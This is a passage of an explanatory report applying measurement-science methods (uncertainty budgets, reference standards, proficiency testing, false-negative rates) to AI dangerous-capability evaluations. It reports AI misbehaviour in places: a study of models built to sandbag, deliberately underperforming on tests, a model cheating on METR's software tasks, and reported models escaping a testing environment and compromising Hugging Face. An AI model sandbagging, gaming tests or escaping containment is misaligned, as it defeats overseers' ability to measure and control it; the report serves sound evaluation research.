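| Score on tasks like these under any reasonable protocol | All four | 0.62 ± 0.15 |

A developer could honestly publish the first row and a journalist could mistake it for the third, so the report has to state, next to the interval, which claim it applies to.

The uncertainty budget shows where extra work would reduce the uncertainty. Increasing the test from 100 tasks to 1,000 would narrow the widest interval from ±0.15 only to about ±0.11, because the other three components would not change. Averaging over four configurations on the original 100 tasks would narrow it to about ±0.12 and would need 400 attempts instead of 1,000.

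The arithmetic assumes that the components are independent. If the grader happens to favor the scaffold that produces the longest reports, the evaluator should add those two components directly, which gives 0.07 instead of 0.054 and makes the result 0.62 ± 0.17. The factor of 2 is also an approximation. It holds when the total has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but it gives too narrow an interval when one large component is estimated from only a few repeat readings, as it would be if the evaluator tried just three configurations.

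### An error that points one way

The elicitation component of the uncertainty budget covers how much scores vary among configurations that the evaluator tried or could easily have tried. It does not cover the possibility that all of them were poor. A better prompt or scaffold, or a higher token limit, might have raised the score. Poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more.

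In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software repair, solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks in ten runs at temperature 0 with a simple scaffold. At temperature 1.0, the setting its developer suggests, it averaged 31.4%. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get more consistent results would have reported a score about 11 points too low. Running the test ten times would only have made that score look more reliable, because systematic errors, as UKAS describes them, stay unchanged when a laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Another model in the study, Devstral-2, scored the same at both settings with that scaffold, so the size of the error on one model is a poor guide to its size on another.

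Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is claimed to measure. A protocol score has no method bias, because the method defines the quantity, although Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias* points out that a laboratory may still introduce a bias of its own. If someone uses the score to estimate the ceiling, the interval 0.62 ± 0.15 is misleading, because it treats 0.47 and 0.77 as equally plausible. Another prompt that scores 0.50 is only a worse prompt, and gives no reason to think that the ceiling might be lower than 0.62.

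**Correcting the score.** The GUM assumes that a laboratory has already corrected its result for every significant systematic effect it recognises. *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty* (2005) supports this with a simulation of 125,000 cases, in which estimating the bias and always correcting for it consistently performed best. However, Eurachem says that before correcting for a bias, a laboratory should understand its cause, be able to determine its size reliably, and have a correction that works for all samples within the method's scope. The correction should also add less uncertainty than it removes.

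An evaluator can sometimes meet these conditions for a single known shortcoming. Suppose it ran all 100 tasks with a modest token budget, reran 25 of them with a much larger one, and found that the model solved three more. The estimated gain is 12 points, with a standard uncertainty of about

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.065

Combining this with the task, grader and serving components gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.084 and a corrected result of 0.74 ± 0.17. The correction is worth making because its uncertainty, 0.065, is well below the 0.12 error it removes. But the correction covers only the token budget. The evaluator has no data to estimate the gain from prompts and scaffolds that nobody has tried, and if it had the data, it would use the better prompt or scaffold instead.

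**Widening the interval on one side.** Sometimes a laboratory knows the bias but cannot apply the correction to every result. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, propose an interval that is longer on one side. If U is the expanded uncertainty that the corrected result would have had, and δ is the bias, which is negative when the result is too low, then the interval extends

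U − δ above the result and U + δ below it

with neither allowed to fall below zero. In the example, U is 0.17 and δ is −0.12, so the result is 0.62 with 0.29 above it and 0.05 below. This covers the same range as the corrected result, 0.57 to 0.91.

The usual alternative is to treat the bias as another uncertainty component and add its square to those of the others. *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (2019) notes that the GUM gives no rule for an uncorrected result and that this formula is a common choice. Here it would give 0.62 ± 0.29, which extends down to 0.33, an implausibly low value for the ceiling. Phillips and colleagues examined adding the square of the bias to the square of the already doubled uncertainty. When the bias was twice the standard uncertainty, the resulting interval contained the true value less than 80% of the time instead of 95%.

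The one-sided interval still needs a value for δ. NIST's statistics handbook advises laboratories that don't fully understand what causes a bias to report the measurement as taken and adjust the uncertainty, but this assumes they have observed how large the bias is.

**Reporting a lower bound.** An evaluator with no estimate of the missing ability can leave the upper end open. Using the task, grader and serving components, which combine to 0.054, it would calculate

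0.62 − 1.645 × 0.054 ≈ 0.53

and report with 95% confidence that the ceiling for tasks of this kind is at least 0.53. (The factor is 1.645 instead of 2 because all of the 5% risk now lies on one side.) Provided that the 0.62 comes from tasks that the evaluator kept out of tuning, this statement holds however weak the elicitation was. It is useful for showing that a model is dangerous and nearly useless for showing that it is safe, which is what a developer usually wants from the test.

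When a laboratory cannot reasonably evaluate a component of uncertainty, such as sampling, ILAC's guidance favours stating in the report that the component was left out. An AI evaluator could likewise state that its uncertainty estimate leaves out the effect of elicitation beyond its stated protocol.

The parallel with sampling is imperfect because elicitation is the evaluator's own work. When a water laboratory leaves sampling out of its uncertainty estimate, the reason is often that the customer filled the bottle, and the customer can find out how that was done. Elicitation may well be the largest component of an evaluation's uncertainty. If a disclaimer were enough to exclude it, an evaluator could put minimal effort into elicitation and still issue a formally complete report.

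The disclaimer is much more useful if the evaluator adds what it knows. For the model in the example, it could report 0.62 ± 0.11 under the stated protocol, list the configurations it tried and the resources it used on them, and give the 12-point gain from the larger token budget. It should also say that the omitted uncertainty lies almost entirely above the reported score.

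## What can a result be compared with when there is no reference standard?

An evaluator that reports a score of 0.62 ± 0.11 under its own protocol has stated its uncertainty, but an assessor would still ask what reference the score can be traced to. No chain of calibrations links a hacking score to SI units, so the main traceability rule in ISO/IEC 17025 matters less to AI evaluators than the fallback in clause 6.5.3, which accepts certified reference materials or agreed methods instead.

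Accreditation bodies accept that some laboratories need this fallback. UKAS's *Guidance and Policy on the Selection and Use of Reference Materials* says that traceability may not always be feasible. IAS, an American accreditation body, makes applicants responsible for finding an alternative (IAS, 2025). Its policy covers organisations that produce reference materials or run proficiency tests, so a future supplier of AI reference items would face the same question as its customers.

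A joint declaration by BIPM and three other international bodies gives three examples of acceptable references: hardness scales, the reference standards of the World Health Organization (WHO), and measurement procedures accepted by the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine. The WHO standards are the closest parallel to AI evaluations. Equal weights of a vaccine can differ in strength, so potency can't be measured in grams. Instead, WHO fills a large batch of vials with one preparation, has several laboratories test it, and assigns it a number of International Units. Manufacturers compare their own products with the vials. When the batch runs low, WHO tests a new one against the old. The unit is defined only by the vials, but laboratories that use them get comparable results.

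A good reference of this kind must be stable over time, homogeneous (the same in every portion) and similar enough to real samples to present the same measurement difficulties. AI evaluators have four candidates.

| Candidate | Stable? | Homogeneous? | Representative of the newest models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen open-weight model | Yes, if the evaluator controls the servers | Yes, all copies are identical | Only for a few months |
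| Sequestered test set | Until the questions leak | Yes, everyone faces the same set | Only in the subjects it covers |
| Human baselines | Doubtful, since people's skills and tools change | No, people differ widely | Poor for long tasks |
| Common statistical scale | Can shift when tasks or models join | Depends on the tasks behind each score | Yes, but with wide intervals at the top |

### A frozen model as a reference item

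The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can store a copy and confirm with a checksum that it has not changed. Copies of the model therefore vary less than bottles of a reference solution. The servers that run the model are less dependable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looks for a provider with "stable, correct inference" before it evaluates an open model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An evaluator that wants a reference item would do better to run the model on its own machines with fixed software.

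Suppose the evaluator runs such a model on its 100 security problems every month, and the model usually solves 40, with a standard deviation of 2. After an update to the scaffold, the model solves 31. Since the model has not changed, something else in the evaluation has, and the evaluator can look for the fault before testing a new model. This check works even if nobody knows how many problems the reference model ought to solve. The model could also be used for traceability, but several organisations would first have to test it under one published protocol and agree on a value.

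The weakness of open models as references is that they trail the strongest models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on ExploitBench, 41 tasks that ask a model to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A reference model that always fails at this stage can't show whether the test works there, so it would be useless as a positive control, a test item known to have the property being measured.

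A weak reference model can also fail to reveal faults in the scaffold. If the scaffold loses track of the work after 20 million tokens, a model that stops after 2 million will score as usual. Evaluators would have to replace the reference with each generation of models and run the old and new ones side by side, as WHO does with its vials.

### Test data that developers never see

NIST launched a different kind of reference in July 2026. Developers submit models to its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) but never see the test questions. NIST (2026) plans to publish the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for every eligible model. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST expects to expand it in four phases without fixed dates. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the first tests are for models that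 handle images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video. None of these is an obvious proxy for the dangerous capabilities that regulators worry about, and NIST cautions against assuming that early results predict performance across real-world uses.

AITE should make models easier to compare, but it does less for evaluators who want to check their own methods. Because the data are kept secret, an outside evaluator can't run its own scaffold on them. It could instead run its own test on several models that NIST has scored and check whether the rankings match. This will be possible only once NIST has published results for many more models, and only in subjects that both tests cover.

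Sequestered data also has to stay secret during testing. If an evaluator sends private questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives them. For open models, METR avoids this by requiring the provider to keep no data. The model being tested can also be a threat. PYMNTS notes that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

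### Human working time as a unit

METR measures AI models in a unit that everyone understands. Its 50% time horizon works like AISI's 80% horizon, except that the model has to succeed only half the time. The current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, its length is

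∛(2 × 3 × 4.5) = 3 hours

Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α reflects the model's ability and β how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β. If α = 3.5 and β = 0.5, with time measured in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed about 62% of the time on tasks half as long and 38% on tasks twice as long.

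The tasks correspond to a laboratory's calibration solutions, and the human times correspond to the concentrations on their labels. METR's time measurements may well be traceable to the SI second, but nobody has checked the skill of the people being timed against a reference. METR says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires know less about the task than a professional doing similar work in their own job.

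Many of the labels are also estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and report that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

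Published intervals for time horizons are wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. For a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it marks estimates above that as unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* explains that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

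A scoring decision can matter even more than the interval. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

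The usual intervals already reflect the small number of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts that effect at often a factor of 2 in both directions. They leave out doubt about the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added this component and found:

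- The intervals became 14% wider when they included the uncertainty in the human times.
- Allowing for people who attempted a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28.
- The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

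The doubling time depends on ratios, so it would not change if METR's human times were all wrong by the same factor. If every human time is really twice what METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. Similarly, a balance that reads 10% too high still shows correctly that one sample weighs twice as much as another. This reasoning fails if the percentage error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well as the individual horizons.

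Equal ratios between time horizons may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI, instead of assuming a straight line as METR does. The relationship is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for a model. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve fitted held-out data better than the straight line did. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether the relationship changes again beyond that length.

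Better human baselines would be expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. By the time they finished, testing newer models might require even longer tasks.

An hour on METR's scale may also differ from an hour on another organization's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are shaky because the comparison relies on horizons extrapolated from another index, but gaps this large suggest the companies' tasks are a different kind of work. An evaluator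 that quotes a horizon in hours should therefore name the task suite, just as an engineer who quotes a Rockwell hardness names the scale.

### Scales without an outside unit

Evaluators can also compare models on a scale that isn't tied to an external unit. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised school tests, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on who solved what. Epoch AI, a research group, uses it to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. AISI and CAISI use a similar method for cyber capability, on a scale where a 400-point gap is a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a model 200 points above it has about a 76% chance, and a model 400 points above it has a 91% chance, or odds of 10 to 1.

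This approach lets evaluators compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tasks or models overlap. When there is little overlap, the intervals are wide. AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on their scale using ExploitBench alone, and its interval was wider than those of models that had attempted more tasks.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Nguyen and Fithian point out that one can stretch or shift such a scale without changing how well it fits the data. Refitting the scale with new tasks may also move older scores, so an evaluator would have to record which version it used. A single number can also hide differences between models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, took the two models at the top of Epoch's index and tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work. They roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower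 than Claude Fable 5.2 on the real tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### When several institutes test the same model

All four candidates need comparisons between organisations before they could satisfy clause 6.5.3, and governments have started to run some. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. For its first exercise, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The network published the results for two benchmarks that all three had run (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and its F1 score combines precision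 and recall.

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD 2.0 F1 score (%) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, the first results differed by more than 5 points even though all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, about twice their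 combined uncertainty of 0.8, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same worked examples, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty that the British and American institutes stated. Each institute's figure reflected how precisely it had measured the model with its own prompt, not how far another competent team's result might be from its own.

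The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

The third exercise tested agents and included participants from eight countries and the European Commission. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the cybersecurity part, in which teams from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks. The teams all started with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then each varied different settings. One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, whereas AISI later found large gains with newer models.

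This design was closer to a ruggedness test than to an interlaboratory comparison. The teams divided the variations among themselves, so the exercise showed which settings matter but not how much the teams' results would have differed if each had tested the models independently. The same is true of the Kimi K3 evaluation, in which AISI and CAISI published one joint set of results.

Independent comparisons would be hard to interpret for the longest tests, because attempts are expensive and evaluators run few of them. AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it completed all 32 steps in one of the ten. If a model's true success rate on such a test were 30% and two institutes each made ten attempts, the difference between their results would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. One institute could therefore report 10% and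 the other 50% without either having made a mistake.

### Proficiency testing and the z-score

Joint exercises help participants learn from one another, whereas proficiency testing is used to assess their performance. ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run proficiency testing schemes, requires the provider to supply suitable items, plan how it will evaluate the results, and take precautions against collusion between participants. The institutes in the first joint exercise met every week and debugged their code together, which helped them find errors but would have defeated the purpose of a proficiency test.

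For an AI scheme, the item could be a frozen open-weight model, which every participant tests on the same 100 problems under the same protocol. The provider sets an assigned value, its best estimate of the right answer, and a standard deviation for proficiency assessment, which expresses how much scatter is acceptable for the purpose of the test. Each participant then receives a z-score:

z = (participant's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation for assessment

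Suppose the assigned value is 60%, the standard deviation for assessment is 5 points, and an evaluator reports 48%:

z = (48 − 60) ÷ 5 = −2.4

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action. A competent participant will score outside ±2 by chance in about one round in 20, so this evaluator should check its records but not assume that its method is wrong. A second warning in the next round would normally justify a full investigation.

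The provider can also judge the evaluator by its own claims. A score on fixed tasks under a fixed protocol, with an AI grader, might have a standard uncertainty of 3.3 points, as in the uncertainty budget for the model that solved 62 tasks. If the assigned value has an uncertainty of 1.5 points, the difference in units of the combined uncertainty, known as a zeta score, is

−12 ÷ √(3.3² + 1.5²) ≈ −3.3

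The evaluator was therefore further off than its own uncertainty estimate allows. Either it departed from the protocol or its uncertainty budget omits something important.

Chemists can sometimes obtain the assigned value by preparing a sample with a known amount of the substance, but an AI scheme would have to take it from the participants' consensus or from a few expert organisations. With few participants, one bad result can distort the consensus. If two evaluators report 60 and one reports 48, the average is 56, and the third evaluator's z-score is only −1.6, which counts as satisfactory. The median is still 60, so a z-score based on it would still give a warning.

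The provider's choice of standard deviation matters just as much. With Singapore's 77.5 as the assigned value for SQuAD 2.0, a standard deviation of 5 points would give all three institutes satisfactory scores. With 2 points, the British institute would score −2.1 and the American one +2.6, and both would receive warnings. But the American institute had put the most work into its prompt. Its warning is legitimate if the scheme is meant to check whether participants can follow a protocol. If the aim is instead to check how well they can elicit a model's best performance, the highest score may be the best answer, unless the model cheated or had seen the questions. A scheme for elicitation would therefore need to treat high and low results differently, which the ordinary z-score does not do.

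### Agreement between evaluators who share their tools

Consensus values also fail when participants make the same mistake. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems, but a fault in a popular scaffold costs it about eight. Three evaluators use that scaffold and report 51, 52 and 53. A fourth has built its own and reports 60. The median is 52.5, and with a standard deviation for assessment of 2.5 points, the fourth evaluator's z-score is

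(60 − 52.5) ÷ 2.5 = +3.0

This is an action signal, so the provider would ask this evaluator to look for a mistake, even though it is the only one with the right answer. The other three would pass easily. Adding ten more evaluators that use the same scaffold would make the consensus look more precise without bringing it closer to 60.

Shared tools are common in AI evaluation. AISI developed an open-source framework called Inspect, which the first joint exercise used alongside another platform. METR moved to Inspect from its own software in January 2026. A shared framework saves work and makes results easier to reproduce, and its faults may be found sooner because many people use it. But when two evaluators both run Inspect with the same scaffold and the same copies of the tasks, they share much of their procedure, and agreement between their results is not an independent check of the shared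 parts.

The third joint exercise found errors that could easily have gone unnoticed if institutes had only compared their results with each other. The two models ran into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, but AISI says the bugs may have led to underestimated success rates. Every institute that used the same machines would probably have made the same underestimate. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI graders disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient for most languages. Institutes that relied on the same grader could have agreed closely on results that human annotators would have rejected.

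Providers of proficiency testing schemes in chemistry commonly ask participants which method they used, to compare results by method. An AI scheme could similarly record the scaffold, the grader, the source of the task files and the model's provider, and run each round twice. In the first run, all participants would follow a common protocol, to test whether they can carry it out. In the second, they would choose their own scaffolds and prompts, and separate teams would rebuild some of the tasks from a written description. If the results agreed in the first run but spread out in the second, the increase in spread would show how much of the agreement came from shared tools.

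## Can a test show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Developers usually hope that a dangerous-capability test will come back negative, so that they can tell regulators and the public that their model lacks the capability. Even when evaluators agree that it does, they may all have missed the same ability. Testing laboratories routinely report negative results, such as no pesticide in a lettuce or no virus in donated blood, and they have methods for estimating how often those results are wrong.

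### How laboratories validate a yes-or-no test

For a result such as "no pesticide found", ILAC accepts false positive and false negative rates in place of a ± figure. *Bewertung von qualitativen Analysen* (2021), the German edition of a Eurachem/CITAC guide, explains how to estimate these rates.

The laboratory runs its test on cases whose true status it knows, as in this example from the guide:

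| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 228 | 1 | 229 |
| Test negative | 5 | 300 | 305 |
| Total | 233 | 301 | 534 |

The false negative rate is the share of cases that have the property but test negative. Here it is 5 of 233, or 2.1%. The false positive rate is 1 of 301, or 0.33%.

Someone who receives a negative result wants a different figure, the chance that this result is wrong. In the table, 5 of the 305 negative results (1.6%) are wrong, but this share depends on how common the property is. With ten times as many positive cases, the same test would give about 50 false negatives alongside the 300 true negatives, and 14% of its negative results would be wrong.

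Showing that an error rate is small takes many trials. Suppose a laboratory tests 59 positive cases and detects them all. If the true false negative rate were 5%, the probability of detecting all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%. To claim 1% it needs 299 cases without an error, and to claim 0.5% it needs 598. These tests only set an upper limit on the rate, and Eurachem/CITAC says that even a rough estimate usually takes five to ten times as many cases. *Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis* (Hibbert, Teo and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum for reliably estimating a 1% false positive rate at 1,500 negative cases.

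Regulators have set error limits that laboratories can realistically show they meet. A European decision on residue testing, reproduced by EUR-Lex (2022), allowed screening only by validated methods that wrongly cleared fewer than 5% of samples at the level of interest. Laboratories then had to confirm any suspicious result by a second method.

An AI evaluator has a similar arrangement if it runs cheap automated tasks first and pays for longer tests only when a model does well on them. Nobody re-examines the models that do badly, so a miss at the first stage is final. If the first stage misses 10% of capable models and the second misses 5% of those that remain, the whole procedure misses

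1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

Eurachem/CITAC accordingly advises laboratories to estimate error rates for the whole procedure.

### What "not detected" means

The water laboratory's repeat measurements on water with very little lead have a standard deviation of 0.1 µg/l. If blanks average zero, the laboratory declares lead present when a result exceeds the critical value of 1.645 × 0.1, or about 0.16 µg/l. The limit of detection is about twice that, 0.33 µg/l.

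A sample that reads 0.1 µg/l is therefore "not detected". According to the Analytical Methods Committee's *The edge of reason* (2019), a technical brief published by the Royal Society of Chemistry, the laboratory can infer with at least 95% confidence that the true concentration is below 0.33 µg/l, but not that the water contains no lead. The laboratory reports "less than 0.33 µg/l", and the committee recommends that it also tell the customer how it calculated the limit. The committee warns that a limit based on the scatter within one batch can be far too low if results vary more from day to day.

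An evaluator can treat a model that fails every task in the same way. If the model has a chance p of success on each attempt, the probability that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

Zero successes in 50 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the model's success rate. This is also the test's limit of detection, since a model with a 5.8% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

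| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Cost at $10 per attempt | An attacker's chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $100 | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | $500 | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | $3,000 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | $30,000 | 5% |

The last column matters when an attacker can retry without anyone noticing. Even a 1% success rate gives such an attacker a 39% chance of breaking in within 50 attempts. To show that this chance is at most 5%, the evaluator has to record nearly 60 failures for every attempt the attacker will make.

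This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. If the 50 attempts are ten at each of five tasks, the evaluator has learned a good deal about those five tasks but little about others. The sample size for estimating the share of similar tasks the model could solve is then five, and the upper bound on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

Elicitation also limits the claim. If an evaluator ran only the AISI cyber tasks that models solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million, and used the smaller budget, it could record 300 failures in a row and report an upper bound of 1.0% on the success rate. That bound would be correct at that budget, but a user with more tokens could solve some of the tasks. A faulty scaffold or a misleading prompt could have the same effect, and another 3,000 attempts with the same setup would not correct the error.

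Just as a laboratory reports "less than 0.33 µg/l", the evaluator could report: "The model failed all 300 attempts, ten at each of 30 tasks. Under protocol 7, its success rate on these tasks is below 1.0%, and it can solve fewer than 10% of tasks like them, each with 95% confidence."

### Positive controls

Chemists use positive controls to find out what a method misses, and Eurachem/CITAC recommends mixing them, at relevant concentrations, in with the routine samples.

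As a positive control, an evaluator can use a model that readily solves the tasks. If that model fails, something is wrong with the test machines, the scaffold or the grader. But this control cannot show whether the evaluator's elicitation would uncover an ability that a model does not show by default. For that, the evaluator needs a model that scores poorly in an ordinary test but whose makers have confirmed that it has the ability. Researchers have made models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do worse on some tests than they could.

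Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models to test how well evaluators can deal with sandbagging. The researchers, from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. These two had to be capable of scoring at least 10 percentage points higher than they did on at least one test. The other three could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion but did not affect their scores. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

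The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two models that were sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that were not. In another 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

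Recovering the hidden ability was much more successful than identifying which models were hiding it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Prompting did not do this reliably, and neither training on other tests' questions nor training the models not to refuse worked. Training on the correct answer sometimes also raised the scores of the three models that were not sandbagging. This made it harder to tell which models were sandbagging, but it need not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do.

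A later paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), also reported full recovery of the withheld ability, in all three of its test models and with a different technique.

These perfect records come from very few models. At 95% confidence, a technique that recovered the withheld ability in two models out of two could still fail on as many as 78% of such models, and one that succeeded on three out of three could fail on as many as 63%. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot offer statistical guarantees. Both of their sandbagging models were made from Llama-3.3-70B, and they caution that ability may be harder to recover from a model that withholds it for its own reasons than from one built to do so.

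In chemical testing, Eurachem/CITAC warns that published error rates can be too optimistic if the samples were far from the threshold and contained little that could interfere. An AI control with a large hidden ability is like a sample with a very high concentration. To estimate a useful false negative rate, an evaluator would need controls that are only just dangerous and come from several different original models. Twenty variants of one model may all respond to the same technique, and would then provide little more evidence than one control.

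### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose an evaluator has 20 suitable controls and its procedure detects the dangerous capability in 18 of them. The false negative rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%. (The simpler formula in Eurachem/CITAC's guide gives 3% to 30%.) The evaluator also estimates a false positive rate of 5% from models that lack the capability. Before testing a new model, it judges that there is a 30% chance that the model is capable. Among 1,000 models like this one, it would expect:

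| | Capable | Not capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 270 | 35 | 305 |
| Test negative | 30 | 665 | 695 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the new model tests negative, the chance that it is capable anyway is 30 ÷ 695, or about 4%. At the top of the confidence interval for the false negative rate, the procedure would miss 95 capable models, and the chance would be 95 ÷ 760, or 12.5%. The point estimate of the false negative rate is 10%, but the interval extends above 15%, so a developer that promised a rate below 15% could not show that it had kept its promise. Eurachem's *New Information Leaflet on performance of 'binary' tests* (2025) announces guidance for medical laboratories on using confidence intervals in this way to judge whether a test meets a clinical requirement.

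The false positive rate hardly affects this answer. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the chance that a model testing negative is capable would rise only from 4% to 5%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on positive controls, which follows Eurachem/CITAC's advice to check at least the more critical of the two error rates.

The starting estimate of 30% affects the answer much more. For a successor to a model that nearly reached the danger threshold, 70% might be more reasonable. A negative result would then leave a 20% chance that the model is capable, or 44% at the top of the interval. Medical laboratories can often look up how common a disease is, but nobody has a comparable figure for new AI models. Eurachem/CITAC notes that some people assume even odds in such cases, but that this is not always sensible.

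The alternative is to report a likelihood ratio, which needs no starting estimate. For a negative result it is the probability of testing negative without the capability, divided by the probability of testing negative with it:

0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5

At the top of the interval the ratio is only 3, which is "weak support" (2 to 10) on a verbal scale that European forensic laboratories use. "Strong support" begins at 1,000, which would require a false negative rate below 0.1%. To show a rate that low, the evaluator would have to detect the capability in more than 3,100 controls without missing one.

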